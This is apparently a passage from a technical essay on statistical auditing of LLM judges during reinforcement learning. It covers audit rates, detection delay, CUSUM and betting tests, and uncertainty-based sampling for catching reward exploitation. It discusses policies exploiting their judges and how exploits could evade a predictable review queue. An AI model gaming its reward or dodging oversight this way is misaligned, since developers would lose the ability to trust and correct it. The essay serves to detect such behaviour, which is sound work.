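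Comparing two checkpoints of a policy on the same prompts should make the comparison more precise. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested prediction-powered comparisons of machine-translation systems on six datasets with real human ratings. They found that comparing two systems on the same inputs was generally more precise than using different inputs for each. They also warn that the usual confidence interval can be unreliable for small samples with coarse rating scales, and they provide a permutation test for those cases.

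### When the judge stops being useful

If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, then 200 human scores alone would give a margin of 0.055. Reaching a margin of about 0.042 without the judge would take about 350 scores, so the judge saves more than 40% of the human work in this example. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive a rule of thumb for the saving in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. When the judge has scored many more rollouts than people have, it reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. A judge with an *R*² of 0.5 halves the number. In resampling experiments on translations, Gao and colleagues found that squared correlations closely tracked the actual savings.

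However, exploitation lowers the correlation. Suppose a policy answers 20% of questions correctly and a judge rejects 5% of correct answers. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, *R*² is 0.59 and using the judge saves well over half of the human labels. If the policy learns to exploit the judge until the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers, *R*² falls to 0.005 and using the judge saves almost no labels.

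With the exploited judge, the simple correction takes about 41% more audits than ignoring the judge to reach the same precision. The corrected average is still unbiased, but the differences between the human verdicts and the judge's scores vary more than the human verdicts do. Chen and colleagues discuss a version of the method that avoids this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight. The best weight is roughly the covariance between the human verdicts and the judge's scores, divided by the variance of the judge's scores. For the exploited judge it is about 0.1, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human verdicts. Developers have to estimate the weight from the audits, which adds some noise when there are few of them.

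Another common method is more sensitive to judge errors. It uses reference labels only to estimate how often a judge accepts correct and wrong answers, then converts the judge's overall acceptance rate into an accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 56 pairings of a model and a judge, using multiple-choice questions with the answer key in place of human reviewers. Even with free judge calls, only six pairings needed fewer labels than checking a random sample of answers. The calculation divides by the gap between the two acceptance rates, so a small gap magnifies every error. With one judge that agreed with the answer key 84% of the time, the method needed four times as many labels as direct checking.

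### Planning the number of human ratings

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) turns these ideas into a plan that a developer can make before anyone starts rating. In its *two-stage sampling design*, the judge rates all *N* outputs, then people rate a random subset of *n*. Planning starts with *n\**, the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge.

That number comes from a standard power calculation. *Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. To detect a difference Δ from a known value with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

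n* = 7.85 × SD² / Δ²

ratings, where SD is the standard deviation of the human scores. If it is 0.4 and the developer wants to detect a fall of 0.08 in average quality, *n\** is just under 200.

Rearranging Kim's variance formula then gives the number of human ratings in the two-stage design:

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

In Kim's example, *n\** is 200 and *R*² is 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 outputs, people need to rate 65 of them. More judge ratings help less and less, because the number of human ratings can't fall below *n\**(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here. When *R*² is only 0.1 and *n\** is 100, doubling the judge's ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings from 95 to 92.

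The plan depends on an estimate of *R*² from a pilot study, and Kim warns that overestimating it leads to too few human ratings. This is a serious problem in a training loop because a pilot at the start would measure the judge before the policy had learned to exploit it. If *R*² fell from 0.7 to 0.4, the 65 ratings would be only as informative as about 106 ratings without a judge, instead of the planned 200. It is safer to plan with a low *R*² and recalculate it from each round of audits. Kim also assumes that human ratings are correct and derives the design mathematically, without testing it on reviewers.

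Studies with pass-or-fail verdicts don't need to estimate *R*² or the standard deviation. Choi and colleagues use a bound which guarantees that a random sample of 738 verdicts has at least a 95% chance of giving a pass rate within five percentage points of the true one. The usual normal approximation requires 385 verdicts in the worst case, so the stronger guarantee requires nearly twice as many.

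### Where random sampling works and where it fails

Uniform random sampling gives an unbiased estimate whatever the pattern of the judge's errors. A policy trained on the audit results could learn to keep its exploits out of a predictable review queue, for example by avoiding the highest scores, but it can't change a rollout's chance of being drawn at random. McCarthy and colleagues assume that election officials draw the precincts only after publishing the counts, and developers can likewise draw the sample after the judge has scored the batch. They also let officials add suspicious precincts to the random ones. Developers can sensibly do the same with suspicious rollouts, as long as they leave them out of the estimate.

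Sampling some groups more heavily than others often does little to improve an estimate of an average. In Kim's calculations it saved at most 12.9% of human ratings, and it can also make the estimate less accurate. Choi and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy from 200 labels after grouping its answers by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the labels matched its size, and 4.6 when every group got the same number of labels. A plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points.

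Random sampling fails when exploits are rare. If 0.1% of rollouts are exploits, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 2,995 audits, or 250 hours of a reviewer's time at five minutes per audit. The patterns that occurred naturally in Lyu and colleagues' original policy were even rarer. Even if the judge had accepted every one, a 95% chance of finding one would have taken about 27,600 audits. Correcting the judge's average score is no better at finding rare exploits. If 1% of rollouts are exploits and the judge overrates each by 0.5, they raise its average by only 0.005. Estimating the correction with a margin of error that small takes nearly 14,000 audits when the differences between the judge's and reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3.

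Exploits take fewer audits to find once they are common, but by then the policy has already learned them. When exploits make up 5% of outputs, which is about the level Lyu and colleagues used to define onset, 59 random audits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

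## How often must people look to catch exploitation in time?

Auditing 59 random outputs will probably find an exploit when 5% of outputs are exploits, but training continues while people read them. *Detection delay* is the number of training steps between the start of exploitation and the alarm. How much delay a developer can accept depends on what the alarm is meant to protect.

To stop the policy from learning mainly from exploits, reviewers have to catch them before they dominate the updates. Deng and colleagues put that point at half of all rollouts. Reviewers may have little time to act. The lexical bias that Wang and colleagues planted went from 20% to 60% of measured outputs in 18 steps, so verdicts that arrived 20 steps late would have come after the whole increase.

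A developer who is willing to discard some training can instead return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy. The alarm has to come while a clean checkpoint still exists and is recent enough to be worth using. Suppose training saves a checkpoint every 20 steps and keeps the latest five. The oldest is 80 to 99 steps old, so if the alarm comes 100 steps after onset, no checkpoint from before onset remains. Even a checkpoint from just before onset isn't fully clean, because the policy has already earned rewards from exploits by then.

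The developer also has to work out which checkpoint is clean, and software can help. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that compared early and late outputs in a run's log, without access to the planted bonus, to narrow down the step where exploitation began. In five of six runs, its best version came within 16 steps of the reference onset. In the sixth it was 82 steps late, though exploitation grew so gradually that other reasonable thresholds put the onset even later. Because the agent could look at later steps, these errors measure how well it can date exploitation afterwards, not how soon it would raise an alarm.

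A late alarm does less harm if audits can repair the policy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, began auditing when about a quarter of training rollouts were already exploits. On programming problems, their best method brought the share close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. But the auditor was a strong verifier that checked a third of the accepted rollouts before each update. At the start, exploits alone made up about 62 of the 256 rollouts, so human auditors would have had to judge more than 20 rollouts per step.

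### Where the delay comes from

Reviewers first have to wait for an exploit to turn up in their sample. If they audit *n* random rollouts per step, a fraction *q* of rollouts are exploits, and they recognise an exploit with probability *s*, the average wait is 1/(*nqs*) steps. With three audits per step, an exploit share of 1.3%, and reviewers who recognise every exploit, the average wait is about 26 steps.

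Turnaround, the time between the policy writing a rollout and the verdict coming back, is added to this wait. A turnaround of 50 steps makes the total 76. If the developer wants three confirmed exploits before raising an alarm, the sampling wait triples and the total becomes 127 steps. (A growing exploit share would shorten the wait.)

Fifty training steps may take less than an hour. The main runs by Lyu and colleagues averaged 4.8 hours for 300 steps, or about one minute per step. At that pace, a verdict needed within 50 steps would have to come back within 48 minutes, and one that came the next morning would arrive after the run had ended. If each audit took five minutes, three audits per step would keep about 16 reviewers busy at once. Larger models usually take longer per step, which gives reviewers more time. If reviewers still can't keep up, the developer has to pause training at fixed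 points and wait for the verdicts.

Reading in batches also adds delay. Auditing 150 rollouts every 50 steps takes as much work as auditing three per step, but it means that nobody can read an exploit until about 25 steps after it appears, on average. Small, frequent samples are therefore better for an alarm, provided that the developer handles the false alarms that frequent checks produce.

### What audit rate catches exploitation before onset?

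Before onset, each exploited pattern in Lyu and colleagues' main runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewards. The detection formula for random spot checks also applies here, with each of the *K* exploits having a chance *r* of an audit. A 95% chance of catching at least one requires

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

Requiring three exploits roughly doubles the rate.

| Rewarded exploits before onset | Audit rate to catch one | Audit rate to catch three |
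|---|---|---|
| 234 | 1.3%, about 3 reviews a step | 2.7%, about 7 reviews a step |
| 804 | 0.4%, about 1 review a step | 0.8%, about 2 reviews a step |

These rates are only calculations from one study of a small model with planted tricks, which used an automated checker instead of human reviewers. They also assume that reviewers recognise every exploit and respond immediately. If reviewers recognise only 60% of exploits, the 1.3% rate rises to 2.1%.

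Skipping rejected rollouts saves work here too. If the judge accepts about a fifth of rollouts, auditing 1.3% of only the accepted ones reduces the work from three reviews every step to about two every three steps, with the same chance of catching an exploit. The saving shrinks as the judge accepts more rollouts.

Slow reviews can make early detection impossible. Suppose onset comes at step 100 and the 234 rewarded exploits occur at an even rate. If each review takes 50 steps to come back, reviewers can return verdicts before onset only on the 117 exploits from the first half, so the audit rate has to double to about 2.5%, or six or seven reviews a step. Real exploits become more frequent as training reinforces them, so fewer than half would occur that early.

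The effect is larger when exploitation starts quickly. In the run where claims of authority reached onset at step 60, the judge initially accepted about 3.3 such claims per step. Reviewers could return verdicts in time only on claims from the first ten steps, about 33 in all. Catching at least one with 95% probability would take an audit rate of 8.7%, or 22 reviews per step. In the second run with the same pair of patterns, onset came at step 50, so no audit rate would have been high enough.

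### Why frequent looks cause false alarms

Most judges make some mistakes from the start, so one wrongly accepted answer doesn't show that exploitation has begun. Suppose reviewers normally reject 2% of the rollouts that the judge accepts, and the developer wants an alarm when that rate rises. If the developer applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to 20 separate batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

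Testing the running total after every audit has the same problem, because the developer can stop whenever chance makes the total look worst. A stricter test at each look helps, but the developer then has to decide in advance how many looks to take.

Statisticians call the general task sequential change detection. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes two measures of such methods: the average detection delay and the *average run length*, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. A developer chooses an acceptable run length and then tries to keep the delay short.

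### A cumulative-sum chart, step by step

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps one running score. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give it as

M_n = L_n × max(M_(n−1), 1)

*M* is the score after audit *n*, and it starts at zero. *L* is the probability of the latest audit result if exploitation has begun, divided by its probability if it hasn't. The developer chooses a normal rejection rate and a rate high enough to raise an alarm, here 2% and 20%. A rejection then multiplies the score by 0.20/0.02 = 10, and an approval multiplies it by 0.80/0.98 = 0.82. The chart's name comes from an equivalent version that adds logarithms.

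In this invented series, reviewers approve the first six rollouts and then start to reject some. The last column is for the betting test described below.

| Audit | Reviewer's verdict | CUSUM score | Betting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | approve | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 6 | approve | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 7 | reject | 10 | 3.0 |
| 8 | approve | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| 9 | reject | 82 | 24 |
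| 10 | approve | 67 | 20 |
| 11 | reject | 666 | 197 |

With a threshold of 500, the chart raises an alarm at audit 11. The six early approvals don't delay the alarm, because the formula replaces any score below one with one before multiplying.

For *e-detectors*, a broad class of scores defined by Shin and colleagues, a threshold of 500 also guarantees an average run length of at least 500 audits. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the classic CUSUM belongs to this class. At three audits a step, 500 audits cover about 167 steps, so a longer training run needs a higher threshold.

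Raising the threshold adds little delay. Once reviewers reject 20% of accepted rollouts, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.30 per audit on average. At a threshold of 500, whose natural logarithm is 6.2, the alarm takes roughly 21 audits, or seven steps at three audits a step. Raising the threshold to 5,000 makes the guaranteed run length ten times as long and adds only about eight audits.

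The chart works less well for changes it wasn't set up to find. At a rejection rate below about 8%, the score in this example tends to fall, so a rise from 2% to 5% could go unnoticed for a long time. A developer can run several charts tuned to different rates and average their scores. Shin and colleagues show that averaging keeps the guarantee.

Detection is also slower when the judge is poor from the start. A chart tuned to a rise from 39% to 65%, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weaker judge, would need about 45 audits to reach a threshold of 500. That is more than twice as many as for a rise from 2% to 20%.

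If reviewers give graded scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts, the developer may not know what distribution the scores follow. Shin and colleagues' method requires only a bound on the scores and a limit on their average under normal conditions. They demonstrated it on point differences in basketball games, where it detected the Cleveland Cavaliers' improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. The threshold guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm.

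### An anytime-valid test, step by step

An *anytime-valid* test keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often someone looks at the results and whenever they decide to stop. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, before each audit, that the reviewer will reject the rollout. The odds are fair if the rejection rate is 2%. Each audit then multiplies the gambler's money by

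1 + λ(x − 0.02)

where *x* is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 9.18, a rejection multiplies the money by 10 and an approval by 0.82, as in the CUSUM chart.

If the true rejection rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 ≈ 1, so the gambler cannot expect a profit. The probability that the betting score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the entire run to at most 5%, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. In the series above, the betting score reaches 24 at audit 9, which raises the alarm.

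This guarantee holds even if the policy and its rejection rate change during training, as long as the rate never goes above 2%. A team can also do more or fewer audits after seeing earlier results, provided it chooses each bet before the verdict is known.

However, the gambler's losses accumulate during a long clean period. After 100 approvals in a row, the money has shrunk to about 1.5 billionths of a unit, and the gambler would need 11 consecutive rejections to reach 20. A CUSUM chart would need three rejections to reach its threshold of 500. The plain betting test is therefore best for a short stretch of training or a single checkpoint.

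For long runs, Shin and colleagues start a new betting score at every audit and combine the scores. Taking the largest gives the CUSUM chart. The alarm threshold can still be 1/α, but it now guarantees an average of at least 1/α audits before a false alarm, instead of a probability of at most α of ever having one.

### Adaptive audits with a valid stopping rule

Betting scores can also estimate an average. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model judges to score every item, then uses those scores to decide which items people should label. Each item's chance of an audit is roughly proportional to the uncertainty of its human label, which is estimated from earlier audits. Every item keeps a minimum chance, and weighting each audited item by the inverse of its chance corrects for the uneven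 selection.

The method keeps a betting score for every possible value of the true average and rules out any value whose score reaches 1/α. The remaining values form an interval that the developer can check after every audit. On Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to a width of 0.10, which is 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 that the best competing method needed.

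The experiments used human labels but estimated a fixed average. Gao, Hu and colleagues assume that all items and labels come from one unchanging distribution, whereas every training update changes the policy. At three audits a step, collecting 870 labels would also take 290 steps, and the average would combine verdicts on 290 different versions of the policy. The method is better suited to measuring a saved checkpoint than to following a run.

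### Outside evaluation as an alarm

Developers can also watch a score from outside the training loop, such as a benchmark with known answers. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that computing platforms running many customers' training jobs stop a job when its outside evaluation score has fallen twice in a row, and keep its best checkpoint.

The rule was tested only in a simulator, with artificial training curves and no real models or reviewers. In 60% of the simulated runs that optimised a learned reward, the evaluation score peaked 55% to 75% of the way through the run and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept rising, apart from noise.

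| Rule | Stopped runs that were exploiting (precision) | Exploiting runs stopped (recall) | Healthy runs stopped (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Training loss did poorly largely because the simulator made it level off at similar points in exploiting and healthy runs. The comparison is still a reasonable picture of what happens when loss contains no information about exploitation, but it doesn't show how often that is the case.

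A method with high recall can still detect exploitation late. The simulated jobs were evaluated after every 15% of training. If the score peaked at 60%, EvalStop would stop the job after drops at 75% and 90%, with only a tenth of training left. Over all jobs, it saved 9.9% of the planned computation. Evaluating every 5% saved 24.1%, while evaluating every 30% saved only 0.7%. Waiting for three drops instead of two reduced the number of stopped jobs from 93 to 57, and waiting for four reduced it to almost zero.

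On tasks with no answer key, the outside evaluation would consist of human verdicts, so reducing its noise would require more human review. When half of answers pass, the pass rate from 100 verdicts has a standard error of 0.05. With that much noise in the simulator, EvalStop's precision was 91.3% and its recall 88.9%. With noise of 0.12, the standard error from about 17 verdicts, precision fell to 81.1% and recall to 69.6%, and EvalStop stopped 14% of healthy runs.

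Real runs might produce more false alarms than these. If a healthy policy has stopped improving and only noise moves its scores, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row. EvalStop also counts a tiny drop the same as a large one, whereas a CUSUM chart on the individual verdicts would account for the size of each change.

### Constant, front-loaded and triggered schedules

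A developer with a fixed number of audits can spread them evenly, spend more of them early, or save some for when a warning sign appears. The table compares three ways to spend 900 audits over 300 steps of 256 rollouts each. For each way, it gives the chance of auditing at least one of the 234 exploits assumed to be rewarded before onset. It also assumes random sampling, perfect reviewers and immediate verdicts.

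| Schedule | Exploits all come in the first 100 steps | Exploits all come after step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: 3 audits a step | 94% | 94% |
| Front-loaded: 6 a step for 100 steps, then 1.5 | 99.6% | 75% |
| Triggered: 2 a step, with 300 held back | 84% before using the reserve | 84% before using the reserve |

Front-loading audits helps if exploitation starts early, but the timing is hard to predict. Onset in Wang and colleagues' runs ranged from step 68 to step 478. Exploitation can also return in another form. In three of Lyu and colleagues' runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern reached onset 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first. A developer who fixed the first exploit and then reduced audits could easily miss a second one 130 steps later.

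Predicting onset can make front-loading less risky. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict when exploits would appear in half of a larger model's rollouts. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average across eight unseen training setups. Estimates from five real runs of each setup were off by 23.5%, so even repeated pilot runs are an unreliable guide to when to audit. The work covered programming tasks with known loopholes, and it isn't clear how well the method would transfer to subtler errors by a model judge.

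Triggered schedules depend on a warning sign that may never appear. If it does appear, 300 random audits have a 95% chance of finding an exploit when the exploit share is 1%. But Wang and colleagues tested two language-model monitors that read the outputs step by step, and each missed exploitation in three of six runs. The training record alone can't provide a reliable trigger either. Some random audits therefore need to continue even when nothing looks suspicious.

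Li and colleagues used a milder form of triggering, setting the number of audits to a fixed share of the accepted rollouts. The number of audits fell automatically as exploits disappeared and the judge accepted fewer rollouts. But it wouldn't fall if correct answers replaced the exploits, because the judge would accept those too.

If nobody knows when exploitation will start, I expect the safest default is to review at a constant rate and keep a modest reserve of reviews for warning signs. The best rate also depends on how much effort reviews take and how much harm missed exploits do.

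### Why old audit labels expire

As the policy changes, a reviewer's verdict on an earlier answer stays correct, but the estimate of how often the policy writes such answers goes out of date. If the share of answers that are exploits rises evenly from zero to 40% over 100 steps, the average of all audits from those steps is about 20%, half the current level. Averaging over fewer recent steps makes the estimate more current but less precise. The last 20 steps would give about 36%, but at three audits a step that leaves 60 audits and a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

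Labels for training or correcting a judge can also become less useful. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair, with correctness determined by an answer key rather than human reviewers. On competition mathematics, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the stronger models' answers for all nine combinations of judge and training method. Retraining on those answers improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

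Those tests compared different models, not successive versions of one policy, and the answers didn't come from a policy trained to exploit the judge. The drop during judge exploitation could be larger, because training favours answers that the current judge gets wrong. Old labels are worth keeping as examples of known exploits. Singh and colleagues found that continuing to train a judge on newer answers gave a better balance between old and new answers than training on either alone. But an alarm has to rely mainly on fresh audits, because a clean result from step 50 gives little assurance about step 150.

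## When does sampling by judge uncertainty or disagreement beat random checks?

In a random audit, reviewers spend most of their time on verdicts that the judge got right. If the judge makes most of its mistakes when it is unsure, reviewers could find more of them by reading the unsure cases first. This works well for measuring the judge's error rate or collecting labels to improve it. It is much less reliable for finding exploits, because training favours exploits that the judge accepts every time.

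### Four signals of uncertainty

A developer can ask the judge how likely its verdict is to be right, but this *stated confidence* tends to be too high. When Choi and colleagues asked eight models to rate their own answers to multiple-choice questions with images, all eight were overconfident on average. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 59.6 for the worst model. More confident answers were still more likely to be right, so a developer can use stated confidence to sort rollouts, though not as a literal probability.

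A developer can also have the same judge score the same rollout several times. A five-to-three split across eight verdicts suggests uncertainty, while eight identical verdicts suggest confidence. Repeated queries multiply the compute needed for judging, unless the judge already votes several times, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' debates. They also detect only random variation, so they would miss a judge's habit of always adding half a point for self-praise.

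An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that share a design but start training from different random weights. Its disagreement is the spread of the members' scores or, if each member votes for the best of several answers, the *vote entropy*:

vote entropy = −Σ p_j ln(p_j)

where *p_j* is the share of members that vote for answer *j*. With 20 members, the vote entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.20 if one dissents and 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. Members usually learn from the same data, so a mistake in the data can mislead all of them.

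Disagreement between separately developed judges can in principle reveal a flaw that only one of them has. How often it does so depends on how many errors the judges share.

### What a human label can settle

A judge may be unsure because it hasn't learned enough, or because the question has no clear answer and people would disagree about it. Statisticians call these *epistemic* and *aleatoric* uncertainty. A human label reduces epistemic uncertainty but does little to settle an ambiguous question, since the next reviewer might say the opposite.

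An ensemble can roughly separate the two. Suppose two members each estimate the probability that answer A is better than answer B. The entropy of a probability *p* is −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest at *p* = 0.5.

| Case | Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of their average | Average of their entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
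| Confident but opposed | 95% | 5% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The average prediction is 50% in both cases. The difference in the last column estimates the part of the uncertainty that more labels could remove. It is zero when both members are undecided and large when they are confident but opposed, because at least one of them must then be badly wrong.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses the average of the members' entropies to discard ambiguous comparisons before training. Their cutoff of 0.6 removes comparisons for which a typical member's probability lies between 29% and 71%. This saved about 5.5% of the training comparisons and improved the policy slightly.

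Ambiguous rollouts still belong in an estimate of how often people disagree with the judge, because they count toward that rate like any others. But they are a poor use of labels when the aim is to improve the judge or find exploits.

### How many labels should unsure verdicts get?

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the judge's error rate, the share of its verdicts that a reviewer would overturn. The developer divides the rollouts by the judge's confidence into *strata*, subsets with their own sampling rates. Stratum *h* contains a share *W_h* of all rollouts and gets *n_h* of the *n* labels. Each label is 1 if the judge was wrong and 0 if it was right, so a stratum with error rate *p* has standard deviation *S_h* = √(p(1 − p)).

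The overall estimate adds up the observed error rates, each multiplied by the size of its stratum. Its variance is

variance = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h

One extra label in stratum *h* reduces the variance by about W_h² S_h² / n_h². If that reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the developer could gain by moving a label there. At the best allocation the reductions are all equal, which makes *n_h* proportional to *W_h S_h*:

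n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k

This rule, called *Neyman allocation*, gives more labels to strata that are large or have mixed results, and fewer to strata where the judge is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

Suppose a judge is confident about 90% of its verdicts and wrong on 2% of them, and unsure about the other 10% and wrong on 30% of them. The standard deviations of the errors are 0.14 and 0.458, respectively. Multiplying each by its group's share of the verdicts gives 0.126 and 0.046, so about 27% of the labels should go to the unsure verdicts. With 200 labels, the allocations compare as follows.

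| Allocation | Confident verdicts audited | Unsure verdicts audited | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 147 | 53 | 1.2 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 1.3 |
| Proportional to stratum size | 180 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Plain random sample | about 180 | about 20 | 1.5 |

Neyman allocation has about 24% less variance than proportional sampling, which would need about 262 labels to be as precise. Almost three quarters of the labels still go to confident verdicts, because these make up so much of the total that even a small error in their estimated rate matters.

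The developer doesn't know the standard deviations in advance. Choi and colleagues suggest auditing ten random verdicts per stratum first and using the results to allocate the remaining labels. They add 0.5 to each stratum's error count and 1 to its sample size, so that a stratum with no errors in ten audits isn't treated as perfect. In the example, ten confident verdicts would most likely contain no errors, and ten unsure ones would contain about three. The adjusted error rates would be 4.5% and 32%, and 36 of the remaining 180 labels would go to unsure verdicts.

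Their method uses only the later labels to estimate the error rate among the rollouts left after the pilot, because pooling the two rounds would bias the result. A stratum whose pilot found few errors by chance gets few further labels, so its pilot labels would count for too much. Because of the pilot, the variance in this case is about 13% below that of proportional sampling instead of 24%.

### Keeping the estimate unbiased

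Uneven sampling makes the raw results misleading. Suppose reviewers audit 200 of 20,000 rollouts and find three errors in 147 confident verdicts and 16 in 53 unsure ones. The raw error rate is 19 in 200, or 9.5%, about twice the true rate of 4.8%.

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this. Reviewers read 147 of 18,000 confident verdicts, so each verdict they read stands for about 122 rollouts. They read 53 of 2,000 unsure verdicts, so each of those stands for about 38. They found 3 errors among the confident verdicts and 16 among the unsure ones, which gives an estimate of 3 × 122 + 16 × 38 = 974 errors, or 4.9% of all rollouts.

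The weights work because they make every rollout count once on average. A rollout with audit probability π counts as 1/π when reviewers read it and as 0 when they don't, so its average contribution is π × 1/π = 1. This holds even if the judge's confidence is badly calibrated, as long as the developer knows each audit probability and none of them is zero.

### Why the ideal allocation gained so little in practice

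Choi and colleagues also tested Neyman allocation with 200 labels, using an answer key in place of human reviewers. Its typical error was 2.41 percentage points, compared with 2.46 for proportional allocation and 4.56 for equal allocation. Even to get 2.41, the developer would have to know the true standard deviations in advance.

Equal allocation did badly because a few groups held most of the answers but got no more labels than the small ones. Neyman allocation barely improved on proportional allocation, reducing the variance by about 4%. The formula for the possible gain explains why:

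variance saved = Σ W_h (S_h − S̄)² / n

where S̄ is the average standard deviation, weighted by stratum size. The saving depends on how much the standard deviation differs between large strata. It changes slowly over the middle range of error rates, from 0.30 at 10% errors to 0.49 at 40%. A judge with 2% errors in one stratum and 30% in another has a much bigger gap, and that is what produced the 24% saving in the example.

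Most of the benefit in this test came simply from grouping the answers. Proportional allocation alone reduced the variance by more than a fifth compared with a plain random sample. Developers can get that benefit without taking labels away from confident verdicts.

### Using disagreement to choose training labels

AERO uses ensemble disagreement to decide which preference labels to request from an oracle while training a policy. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 answers, and 20 reward-model heads (small scoring modules on one shared network) each pick the best. An automatic threshold then divides each batch of prompts into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group. The oracle chooses the better of two answers for each high-entropy prompt, and the ensemble labels the low-entropy prompts itself. The policy trains on both sets of labels, but the ensemble trains only on the oracle's, so that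 it doesn't train on its own mistakes.

The oracle was an 8-billion-parameter reward model rather than a person. Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with online DPO, which gets an oracle label for every prompt, and with SEA, an earlier method that also combines oracle labels with labels from an ensemble. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and a correction removes its bias toward long answers.

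| Policy | AERO | SEA | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 11.7% with 27,300 labels | 11.5% with 45,300 | 8.8% with 64,000 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 15.3% with 31,500 labels | 14.2% with 45,300 | 12.9% with 64,000 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 44.4% with 18,300 labels | 44.4% with 27,300 | 40.5% with 38,400 |

AERO needed about half as many labels as online DPO and did at least as well as either method. The evidence is weaker for the largest policy, which the researchers trained only once per method. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, its results were hard to distinguish from those of online DPO or the untrained model.

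These comparisons mix several design choices. Singhal and colleagues also ran a more informative control, which sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but picked them at random. In three runs with the smallest policy, AERO had a higher average win rate than the control at every number of labels. The oracle judged those wins, so a policy that exploited the oracle would also have scored well. Still, this is direct evidence that uncertain cases can be better than random ones for training a policy and its reward model.

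AERO's extra computation looks worthwhile if people supply the labels. Over three runs of the smallest policy, it took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for online DPO, but saved about 110,000 oracle labels.

The same experiment also shows the danger of leaving confident cases unchecked. AERO picked prompts with low disagreement, then left the ensemble to label the comparison on which it was most confident. In a separate check, the oracle labelled 6,381 of these comparisons and agreed with the ensemble on only 76.4%. In normal use, AERO never sends them to the oracle.

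### Using uncertainty to choose comparisons for people

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea using human preferences between chatbot answers from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Its method estimates the probability that a person would agree with the judge on each comparison. It requests human labels mainly for comparisons that differ from those already labelled and have a probability near 50%, where a label should be most informative. It then generalizes from these labels to similar comparisons and reverses the judge's verdict where disagreement seems more likely than not.

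On coding questions, the method raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2% using about 101 human labels on 2,949 comparisons. The best of four standard classifiers reached 63.2% with 590 labels. For a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels, although repeated runs differed by up to 9.8 points.

Those gains come from the whole method. To isolate the effect of how comparisons were chosen, Zhang, Hung and colleagues replaced the targeted requests with random ones, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

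| How AURA represents the comparisons | Agreement with targeted labels | Agreement with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained representation | 66.88% | 66.35% |
| Untrained representation | 64.72% | 66.13% |

Targeting gained half a point when the method had learned a useful representation of the comparisons and lost 1.4 points when it hadn't. The table gives no ranges, and the half-point gain is smaller than the spread between runs in the tests with GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Most of AURA's benefit probably comes from spreading labels to similar comparisons, because without that step agreement fell below the judge's original level in every version.

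### Why exploits often look confident

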